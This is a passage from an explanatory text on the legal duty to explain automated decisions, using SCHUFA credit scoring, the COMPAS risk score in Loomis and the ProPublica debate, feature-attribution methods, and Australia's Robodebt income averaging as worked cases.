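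Lenders may choose among several methods of picking the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. Another uses the average for all applicants instead.

These methods can give different answers for the same person. Suppose people who just pass the invented test earn 35,000 on average and have been in their jobs for five years. The applicant with 38,000 and three years earns more than they do but is six points behind on job tenure, so a lender that compares her with them reports "length of employment". If the lender instead compares her with all applicants, who average 44,000 and three years, she is level on tenure and six points behind on income, so it reports "income". Both answers are faithful in the sense that the formula used the factor and more of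 it would have raised her score. But "the principal reason" depends on which comparison the lender chose, and she would probably not know which one it was.

An American statement of reasons is usually less informative than a good European one, because it names factors but needn't tell the applicant how much they would have to change. It is easier to obtain, though, since the lender must send it or tell the applicant that she can ask for it, whereas CK had to demand an explanation and then fight for years to get one. A lender whose model doesn't simply add up points also needs a way to estimate how much each input contributed.

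In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that they couldn't use complicated algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The European judges later took a similar view of complexity. A circular is only the regulator's reading of the law, and a later administration can withdraw it, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute.

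### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The agency calculates how likely a person is to meet her obligations by using rules of thumb from cases, matching her data with groups of people who had similar records in the past.

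In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) describes how, for years, banks pointed to SCHUFA's score when people asked why they had been refused credit. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank made the decision. In Bovens's terms, neither would accept that it was the actor who had to answer.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The condition, quoted in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, is that SCHUFA's customers, such as banks, give the score a decisive role in granting credit. A person who wants the agency to explain its score may therefore first have to prove a causal claim, that the score largely determined the bank's decision, without access to the bank's files.

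On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four lawsuits against SCHUFA. The claimants had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the most important criteria, but the Federal Court set those orders aside. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that the Dresden court had not established whether a score had significantly influenced anyone's contract.

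The Federal Court also made this easier to prove. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), claimants need only show that a contract fell through around the time of SCHUFA's report. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, which Hubrig calls the lightning and thunder rule. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*.

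Timing is weak evidence of a cause. Suppose a bank requests a score for each of 100 applicants and refuses 30 of them, 20 because of their scores and 10 because of their incomes. All 30 can show that a refusal followed a score. But the 70 successful applicants can show that a contract followed a score, so we can't tell from the sequence alone how the score affected the decision. The court's rule is still reasonable because it makes SCHUFA look for better evidence, and SCHUFA can ask the bank, its own customer, how it used the score much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

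### How much SCHUFA has to disclose

If a claimant meets this requirement, SCHUFA has to explain more than it did in the past. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports from the full judgments that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data (such as past payment defaults, use of credit and length of credit history) and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse simply by claiming that this would reveal a protected algorithm.

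The same court had decided very differently in 2014, under an older law. It treated four things as secret: the formula, the general quantities used in it, the weighting of individual elements and the way SCHUFA formed its comparison groups (Blasek, 2025).

The letters SCHUFA sent in 2023 contained a risk rating for each type of data, but the court found them inadequate. A person might learn from such a letter that SCHUFA rated her payment history as low risk and her use of credit as high risk. Without the weights, she couldn't tell whether the high-risk rating had greatly lowered her score or hardly affected it.

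The letters also gave each claimant a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. According to Rijo, the Federal Court questioned whether the duty to explain covers this score. CK's case shows why the difference matters. She had received a favourable result, but the phone operator acted on an unfavourable one, so even a perfect explanation of the favourable result would not have told her why she was refused.

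Some courts had gone further. In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria ordered SCHUFA to tell a woman how each individual item of data entered into her score, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). This is more useful than a weight for a whole type of data, such as "credit activity in the previous year", which could include several credit card applications. She might want to know whether one of them, perhaps recorded by mistake, had made the difference.

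Hubrig mainly criticizes the Federal Court for letting people learn the weights only after a score has harmed them. She thinks citizens should be able to examine a system that affects their lives before it shuts them out, and she expects other companies that score people, such as insurers and landlords' services, to rely on the ruling. The EU judgment supports the Federal Court's position, since it describes the main purpose of the explanation as allowing people to contest a decision. But the GDPR requires meaningful information "at least" for automated decision-making, so its wording doesn't rule out a wider duty. Hubrig's point is stronger for weights than for personal data, because people can already ask SCHUFA what it has stored about them and correct mistakes, but they can't object to an unfair weighting they know nothing about.

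New German rules on scoring take effect on 20 November 2026, and Reuters reports that they don't make transparency depend on having lost a contract. Hubrig is less hopeful, because she thinks the rules keep the GDPR's requirement that the score be decisive. SCHUFA plans to add information to the free copy of people's data, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new rules*, which relays a report in Der Spiegel. For scores that companies request from 20 November, people will see the data used, the criteria with the greatest weight and a measure of how well the score predicts.

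Since March 2026, SCHUFA has also used a much simpler score, based on 12 criteria instead of about 250. It awards points that consumers can add up themselves, so anyone can now learn how this score is calculated. SCHUFA will continue to use some of its older industry scores until the end of 2028.

Consumers have still complained. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) collected cases from March to May 2026 in which people's scores fell with the change of system although their finances and payment habits had stayed the same. Some asked why and received no specific reason. The cases don't establish how common this is, but they show that a list of points can explain a person's current score without explaining why it fell. The likely cause in these cases is SCHUFA's change of formula, and somebody has to compare the old formula with the new one to find out which change mattered.

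Checking an old score also requires old records. Hubrig describes how journalists revealed in July 2026 that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to develop models and calculate historical scores. SCHUFA had not told people about the archive when they asked for their data. It said it needed the records to develop its methods scientifically, and in October it announced that it would include the archive in its answers to such requests. Keeping old data puts privacy at risk, but nobody could rerun a score from 2023 to test SCHUFA's account of it without the data and model from that year.

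### Does anyone have to know what causes default?

All these duties concern causes in the system. They differ in how much the company must know and tell.

| Rule | What the person must be able to learn | Knowledge the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU judgment in CK's case | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data were used | The mechanism in outline |
| The judges' suggestion in that case | How far different data would have changed the result | Intervention |
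| German Federal Court, October 2026 | How each type of data was rated and weighed | The mechanism, by type of data |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, from factors actually scored | Enough of the mechanism to rank the factors |

None of them requires proof that a factor causes people to default. Under the American commentary, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must tell her so even if she can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness.

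The new German rules set a standard for the factors used in credit scores. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* explains that companies must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data they use are relevant to the calculation. This tests for association, so a factor such as recent house moves can pass even if nobody knows why movers default. Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official text of the act, similarly allows a bank to make a consumer loan only if its check shows that the borrower will probably meet her obligations. The bank can predict this without knowing why borrowers default.

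This is less worrying for lending decisions than it was for pneumonia, where acting on the prediction would have changed the patients' treatment. A lender's records come from people who received loans, and the lender wants to know what will happen if it makes another loan. Refused applicants and changes in the economy remain a problem, but a lender can learn a lot about both by testing its predictions.

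Tests of this kind apply to groups. A single borrower's default can't show that her own rating of 90% likely to pay was wrong. A regional court held in LG Landshut (2025) that a score is a value judgment and so can't be "incorrect". This is too sweeping if it suggests that nothing about a score can be checked. An entry in the file may be false, the program may have miscalculated, or the people it rated as 90% likely to pay may pay only 70% of the time.

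Causes in the world become hard to ignore when a lender gives applicants advice. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup argue that recourse should improve the outcome the model predicts, not just the prediction. If a score rewards people for having an old credit card, an applicant can raise hers by keeping a card she never uses, but this probably won't make her any better at repaying a loan. Getting out of debt might improve both her score and her ability to repay. A lender needs some knowledge of why people default to tell these two kinds of advice apart, but no rule described here requires lenders to have that knowledge.

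From 20 November, German law also bars scores from using a person's age, sex or name, payments into and out of her bank account, or address data, however predictive they are. These bans concern what may justify a decision, which a statistical test can't settle. They also leave some questions for the courts. According to Mittelstand Cafe, the text doesn't make clear whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at her present address, which matters to the woman whose bank counted her house moves against her.

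## COMPAS: testing a causal claim about a secret risk score

In 2016, ten years before SCHUFA lost its blanket claim to secrecy, an American court let a company keep the formula for COMPAS, a criminal risk score, secret, even though a judge had cited the score when he sent a man to prison. A few weeks before the ruling, journalists had published an analysis of COMPAS that many readers took as proof that a defendant's race affected the score. Other researchers later disputed that interpretation. The argument was hard to settle because neither side could change one entry in a defendant's file and rerun the program.

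### What the program scores

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a questionnaire and scoring program from Northpointe. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, reports that the program draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. One question asks whether a parent ever went to jail, but none asks about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but it would not share the calculation.

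In Wisconsin, a COMPAS report gives a defendant three scores from 1 to 10, for the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The scores are rules of thumb based on how the defendant compares with groups of earlier offenders. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offence.

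### Sentencing Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that put him at high risk on all three scores. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison, or for how long. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

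In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program weighed his answers. The court replied that he could check the answers, because his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times he had been arrested before (12). It added that he could also argue that other information showed the score was wrong.

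This lets a defendant correct a false entry but not show how it affected his score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the mistake on his form but couldn't show that it had affected the score. Showing that would have required someone to correct the entry and run the program again.

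The lawyers in the Loomis case disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis said the program treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it scored men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Anyone with access to the program could have tested these causal hypotheses by switching the sex on one file and checking whether the unranked score changed. The court ruled without such a test, reasoning that taking sex into account makes the predictions more accurate.

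The court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised questions about race, and that nobody has validated the program on people in Wisconsin.

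Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. It is unclear what this permits, because considering the score achieves nothing unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and in that case the judge has relied on it to some extent.

The trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The only evidence for this counterfactual was his word and his other stated reasons. As the hotline workers in Allegheny County showed, people can be wrong about how much a score influences them. The judge also said that the score reinforced his other findings. But according to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which he had already counted, so the score couldn't independently confirm what that history showed.

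Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority refused it. In Bovens's terms, the forum gave its judgment after a questioning stage that had largely failed. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

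### Who receives the wrong scores

ProPublica studied Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates with court records to find out who had been charged with a new crime within two years. In a sample of 400 matches, just under 4% were wrong.

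To compare errors, the journalists used the 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

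*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had assembled these data. They had left out people with less than two years of follow-up unless those people had already reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The first two rows of the table hardly change with the correction, because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not. The third row includes both groups, so its percentages are too high.

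The difference in the first row is large, and it matters to anyone jailed because of a mistaken score, but it doesn't show that race caused the scores. Rudin and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people who did not reoffend, this rule wrongly flags Black defendants at a rate about ten percentage points higher than white defendants, because the Black defendants in the data are younger.

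Different reoffending rates have a similar effect. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the researchers who studied the Allegheny tool, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how the rates depend on each other:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In ProPublica's data, *p* is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If *v* were 61% and *m* were 37% for both groups, the score would still wrongly rate as higher-risk 43% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26% of white defendants who did not.

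Northpointe defended COMPAS using its own definition of fairness, and the third row of the table suggests that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. This doesn't make the unequal false alarms acceptable. "Reoffending" here means a new charge, so the rates partly reflect whom the police arrest. Whether a court should tolerate such errors is a question of justification, which people can debate without knowing what produced the scores.

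### The leftover in the regression

The causal interpretation came from another part of ProPublica's analysis. The journalists fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to estimate the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age group, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. They reported that, after allowing for the other factors, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

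This figure applies to one kind of person. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the regression gives

1/(1 + e^(1.526)) = 17.9%

For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the regression adds 0.477 to the log-odds, which raises the chance by 45%, to 25.9%. If both men have ten earlier offences, the chance rises from 76% to 84%, an increase of only about a tenth.

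In the regression, race was still associated with the score after the journalists had controlled for the factors they had. Race itself could not have been an input if the list of questions was complete. The remaining association might come from mistakes in the records, or from other questions, such as those about jobs and schooling, that Black and white defendants tended to answer differently. Or the regression might have described the effect of age or criminal history badly, so that part of that effect was attributed to race. The defendants' reoffending can't have caused the score, because it happened afterwards.

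### How a wrong curve creates a race effect

To see how the last of these explanations works, suppose a score depends only on age. It is 10 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40. Half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The average age is 30 in both groups, but the average score is 6.5 in group A and 4 in group B.

A researcher who doesn't know the formula fits a regression with a straight line for age and a term for the group. The result is

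score = 14.5 − 0.35 × age + 2.5 (for members of group A only)

The formula reproduces every score exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal an error. But it attributes 2.5 points to membership of group A, even though the program gives no points for that membership.

If the researcher instead sorts people into age bands, one for everyone under 25 and another for ages 25 to 45, the formula again fits perfectly. This time it subtracts one point for members of group A, because the 40-year-olds in that group score one point less than the 30-year-olds in group B. The researcher can't tell from the records which formula is right, because they contain no 30-year-old from group A. For such a person, the straight-line formula predicts a score of 6.5 and the banded one predicts 3, while the program would give 4.

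### Reconstructing the age curve

In a 2020 paper, Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica had made this kind of mistake. Northpointe's practitioner guide contained an equation in which the violence score fell by a fixed amount for each year of age. If the equation was right, the scores of people with no other factors raising them should fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

The researchers didn't have most of the questionnaire answers, so they looked at the lowest score in the Broward data at each age. Most of the people with these scores had no criminal history and had been arrested for the first time. The lowest scores fell with age along a curve. Before conversion to a scale of 1 to 10, the lowest general score fell by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, by 0.032 a year until age 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. The lowest violence score fell much more steeply among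 the youngest defendants.

Reading this edge as the program's own age curve requires assuming that the program adds up separate terms, that no factor other than age lowers a score, and that the data include someone at nearly every age with the lowest possible value on everything else. The researchers couldn't check the answers about jobs, schooling and drugs, but they found several people of the same age with identical lowest scores, which would be an odd coincidence if hidden answers were affecting those scores.

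They then subtracted the age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for a more flexible one. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were known.

These small improvements are weaker evidence than they seem. If about half the defendants are Black and a model omits a constant gap of *g* points between them and the others, adding race lowers the squared error by at most *g*²/4. For the linear model, the squared error fell by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011, so the gap must be at least 0.2 points. On the researchers' curve, this corresponds to being nearly four years younger. The gap may have come from unmeasured answers about jobs or schooling, but it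 isn't obviously negligible.

They also wrongly say that ProPublica used a straight line for age. ProPublica's published regression has three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), as does their own rerun of it, which gave a slightly larger race term of 0.521. A similar objection still applies, because the bands are wide. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the regression puts a typical defendant from each group in the same band. On the reconstructed curve, the younger one scores about 0.34 points higher because of age alone. Rerunning ProPublica's regression with exact ages on a flexible curve would show how much of the race term remains.

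Rudin and colleagues showed that the racial explanation had a serious alternative and that the published equation was probably wrong. They did not show that answers linked to race had no effect, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers' reply to their critics, quotes Northpointe's response. The company called the equation an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which suggests that the curve is real. It also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score began to appear. Their first paper had found this relationship surprisingly weak, possibly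 because of the data they used.

### Scores for each input's influence

Software that can run the program many times can also estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Two methods are especially common.

LIME comes from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. LIME makes many altered copies of a file, runs the program on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which entries matter for files very similar to the original.

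Suppose the score in the invented example changes steadily between the ages given. A 30-year-old would gain 0.6 points for each year younger and lose 0.1 for each year older. A straight line fitted evenly around age 30 gives 0.35 in both directions, which is wrong in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this the problem of curvature. They illustrate a second problem with a creature that has six legs and four wings. Someone told this would take it for a bee, and would call it a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. Separate weights for legs and wings can't capture the requirement that both change together.

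Shapley values instead divide the difference between this person's score and the average score, giving each entry in the file a share. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them for explaining models in 2017. The method reveals the entries one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score.

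Suppose a program gives 10 points to anyone with an earlier arrest and 0 to everyone else. It also asks about employment but ignores the answer. Half of all defendants have an earlier arrest, so the average score is 5. A defendant with an earlier arrest and no job scores 10, and the method has to divide the 5 extra points between his two entries. If *v* is the expected score when only certain entries are known, then

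influence of the arrest = ½ [*v*(arrest) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(no job)]

*v*(nothing) is 5, and *v*(arrest) and *v*(both) are 10. The fourth value depends on how the method fills in the missing arrest entry when the only information given is that the defendant has no job. The method could draw the entry from all defendants, which gives 5, or only from unemployed defendants, which gives an expected score of 8 if 80% of them have an earlier arrest.

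| | Missing entry drawn from all defendants | Missing entry drawn from unemployed defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(no job) | 5 | 8 |
| Influence of the arrest | 5 | 3.5 |
| Influence of having no job | 0 | 1.5 |

Both columns add up to 5, and both are correct Shapley calculations. They differ only because the inputs are correlated, which makes each input's share depend on a convention that the defendant may never hear about. The program ignores unemployment, but the second column credits it with 1.5 points because knowing that someone is unemployed helps to predict his score.

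Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued for the first convention in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020) because it corresponds to an intervention on the program's inputs. It is the right choice for someone who wants to know the causes in the system, but it mixes entries from different people. COMPAS uses both present age and age at first arrest, so the method might have the program score an impossible defendant who is 20 now and was first arrested at 35.

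### Using influence scores to contest a decision

A defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to know whether correcting an entry would change it, and Shapley values don't show this. Suppose another program rates people high risk if they have an earlier arrest or no job, each applies to half of all defendants, and the two are unrelated. Three quarters of defendants are then rated high risk. If a defendant's record lists both an arrest and no job, each entry gets a Shapley value of one eighth. But if his lawyer proved that he does have a job, he would still be rated high risk because of the arrest.

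The problem can be much worse in complicated models. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, a large family of methods that includes Shapley values can do no better than random guessing at inferring how changing an input affects the output. They recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

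In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Eric Günther, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues asked whether an explanation narrows down what the program might be. They found that explanations from many popular methods do this only if one already knows the program is fairly simple. This matters for a defendant who receives influence scores but no access to the program, since many different programs could have produced the same scores.

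Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that common explanation methods often picked out different factors for the same prediction, and that the practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. Whoever controls the program can also make such scores misleading.

These results are less damaging for a program like COMPAS. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described it as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. In a model that adds up separate terms, anyone with the formula can see what each entry contributed, as doctors could with the later pneumonia model. Secrecy was the obstacle to explaining Loomis's score, and a method that estimates influence by running the program also needs access to the program.

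### Is race something one can switch?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea behind such regressions. Researchers often define discrimination as the effect of race with everything else held fixed, as if race were a drug given to one of two identical people. She argues that being Black in the United States partly means having a certain position in society, which includes how police, schools and employers treat a person, so race is not separate from the rest of a person's life.

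ProPublica held arrest records fixed when it compared Black and white defendants. If the police search Black men more often, a Black man and a white man who have behaved in the same way will not have the same number of arrests. Comparing men with equal arrest records leaves out this effect of policing, and the two men may have behaved quite differently. If the researcher instead lets arrests change along with race, then schooling, neighbourhood and family history ought to change too, until the comparison is no longer between two versions of the same person. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, researchers can't decide what to hold fixed by statistics alone, because the choice requires a theory of what race is and of which treatment is wrong.

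One reply is that researchers can change what a decision-maker perceives without changing anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin had proposed this in 2011, and experimenters do it when they change the name on a job application. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has since defended such experiments as changing signals of race, not race itself. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to the choice of signal, because someone has to decide what a name stands for. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change or measure separately.

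The first reply hardly applies to COMPAS, because the program has no access to the defendant's appearance and its questionnaire doesn't ask about race. Sen and Wasow's approach fits better. Without any theory of race, an auditor can change the answer about employment or a parent's time in jail, rerun the program, and learn exactly how the change affects the score. This verifies a causal claim about the system. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that no rerun can determine whether raising a person's score because his father went to prison is racial discrimination.

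### What would settle the claim

"Race affected the score" could mean that the program used race directly, that it used answers linked to race, or that unequal treatment in the world shaped the answers. The first two claims concern causes in the system, and someone with access could settle them. The auditor would need the version of COMPAS that Broward County used in 2013 and 2014, the defendants' answers, and the comparison group that turned the totals into scores from 1 to 10. The tests would then be fairly simple:

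- Recalculate every score from the stored answers and compare it with the one the court received. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 40 earlier charges, including violent ones, who had the lowest possible violence score.
- Compare the answers with the original records. If 1% of answers are wrong, about three in four forms with 137 answers will contain at least one mistake.
- List every input the program reads. If race is among them, change it and rerun the file. If it is not, the direct claim is false.
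- Change the answers about jobs, schooling, family and friends one at a time, and record how the score moves.
- Take Black and white defendants of the same age and with the same record, and work out how much each remaining answer adds to the gap between them.

The last calculation is easy if the program adds up separate terms. Suppose having no job adds 0.5 points, and 60% of Black defendants and 40% of otherwise similar white defendants have no job. This answer then contributes 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 points to the gap. Two such answers would account for the 0.2 points calculated above.

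The third claim, about unequal treatment in the world, needs evidence from outside the program. For example, researchers could compare a survey of how often people commit crimes with how often the police arrest them.

Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring process. If so, public officials could have run most of these tests themselves, and it is strange that the state's lawyer had so few answers for the Wisconsin justices. Rudin and colleagues point out that the person being scored doesn't have this access. A court could deal with this by letting an independent expert run the tests under a secrecy order, much as the European judges proposed for CK's credit score.

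That might satisfy a defendant, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the public is also owed an explanation. When courts in dozens of jurisdictions use the same score, a choice by Northpointe's chief executive about what counts as fair can affect defendants in all of them. Citizens therefore need to be able to judge whether this power is legitimate. An expert's sealed report would not let them do that, but a published account of the tests and their results might help a great deal, even without the exact weights.

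## Robodebt: a fully understood program that could not be justified

Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. COMPAS was hard to judge because its formula was secret, but Robodebt's central step was simple division, and government lawyers later described the whole procedure to a court. Officials therefore had complete knowledge of the mechanism, the third level of the earlier table. They still couldn't justify the debts, because the calculation didn't show that any particular person owed money.

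### Dividing a year by 26

Many Australian benefits pay a fortnightly amount that depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of what was then the Department of Human Services. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the department designed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

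The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out the procedure that the department followed from 2017:

1. The department added up a person's pay for the year from the tax data, multiplied it by the share of the year spent on benefits, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a registered letter asking about the difference.
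3. If the postal service reported the letter delivered and nobody replied within 28 days, a compliance officer spread the pay evenly over the recorded period of employment. The officer then calculated what benefit would have been due if the person had really earned that amount every fortnight.
4. If this produced a debt of more than $50, the officer searched the department's records for an explanation and tried twice to phone.
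5. If neither step explained the difference, the officer treated the calculation as accurate enough to conclude that the person owed a debt, and could add a penalty.

An invented example with simplified rates shows what could go wrong. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Her employer has no shifts for her in the other 13, so she claims benefits and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She stays on the employer's books, so the tax record shows $26,000 for the whole year. In this example, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

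| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings after averaging | Overpayment claimed per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights at work, no benefit | $2,000 | $1,000 | none |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |

The department would claim 13 × $425 = $5,525 from her, although it had paid her the right amount. If her employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, the officer would have spread the pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

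Her neighbour earns $1,000 every fortnight of the same year, also claims benefits for the second half, and falsely reports no earnings. The neighbour does owe $5,525. The tax office has the same figure for both women, and both reported the same earnings to Centrelink, so Centrelink cannot tell them apart from these data, though it could do so in minutes from their payslips.

"She under-reported her earnings" was a causal hypothesis about why the figures differed. The officers checked some rival explanations, such as an employer appearing under another name or an earlier debt for the same period. But their instructions included no independent test of the most obvious one, that the person's pay had varied during the year. They couldn't even use the person's own fortnightly reports in the calculation unless they had verified them in a conversation.

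### From a typical earner to a particular person

Averaging assumed that people earn about the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that this was untrue of many people on benefits, and that experts had long known this. The government had even encouraged irregular work. Austaxpolicy describes measures such as the Working Credit, which let people keep more of their benefits when they took casual jobs.

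The rule would have been unsafe even if its assumption of steady earnings had been true of most people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 800 of 1,000 benefit recipients earn steadily and 200 earn more in the months when they are off benefits. One in twenty people in each group under-reports. The computer does not flag the 760 honest steady earners, because their reports match the average. It flags the 40 steady earners who under-reported and all 200 uneven earners. Only 50 of these 240 people have under-reported, so nearly four in five of those flagged have done nothing wrong.

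This happens because the comparison flags people who don't fit the rule. Of those flagged, 21% had under-reported, compared with 5% of all recipients, so a mismatch can be a sensible reason to check someone's file. But it can't show which of the 240 people owe money, or how much.

A lawyer quoted by LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' society, explains that the law required Centrelink to be satisfied that the individual had been overpaid in a given fortnight, and that an annual figure can't establish this. Centrelink had used averaging before Robodebt, but the same article reports that a later public inquiry found it did so fairly rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. If a recipient agrees that her pay was steady, her agreement provides the evidence missing from the average.

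### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato worked at a cafe in the 2011–12 financial year and began full-time study in February 2012. Between April and June she qualified for $2,882.20 of Austudy, a benefit for older students. The department calculated this amount from the earnings she reported.

More than five years later, in September 2017, the department wrote to her about that year's earnings. It used an address she had left in 2014. She had no duty to update it, because she wasn't receiving benefits at the time. The postal service reported the letter delivered. In February 2018 a compliance officer phoned her on two consecutive days and left messages. Less than an hour after the second message, the officer decided to spread her year's pay of $24,811 evenly over the year, or about $950 a fortnight.

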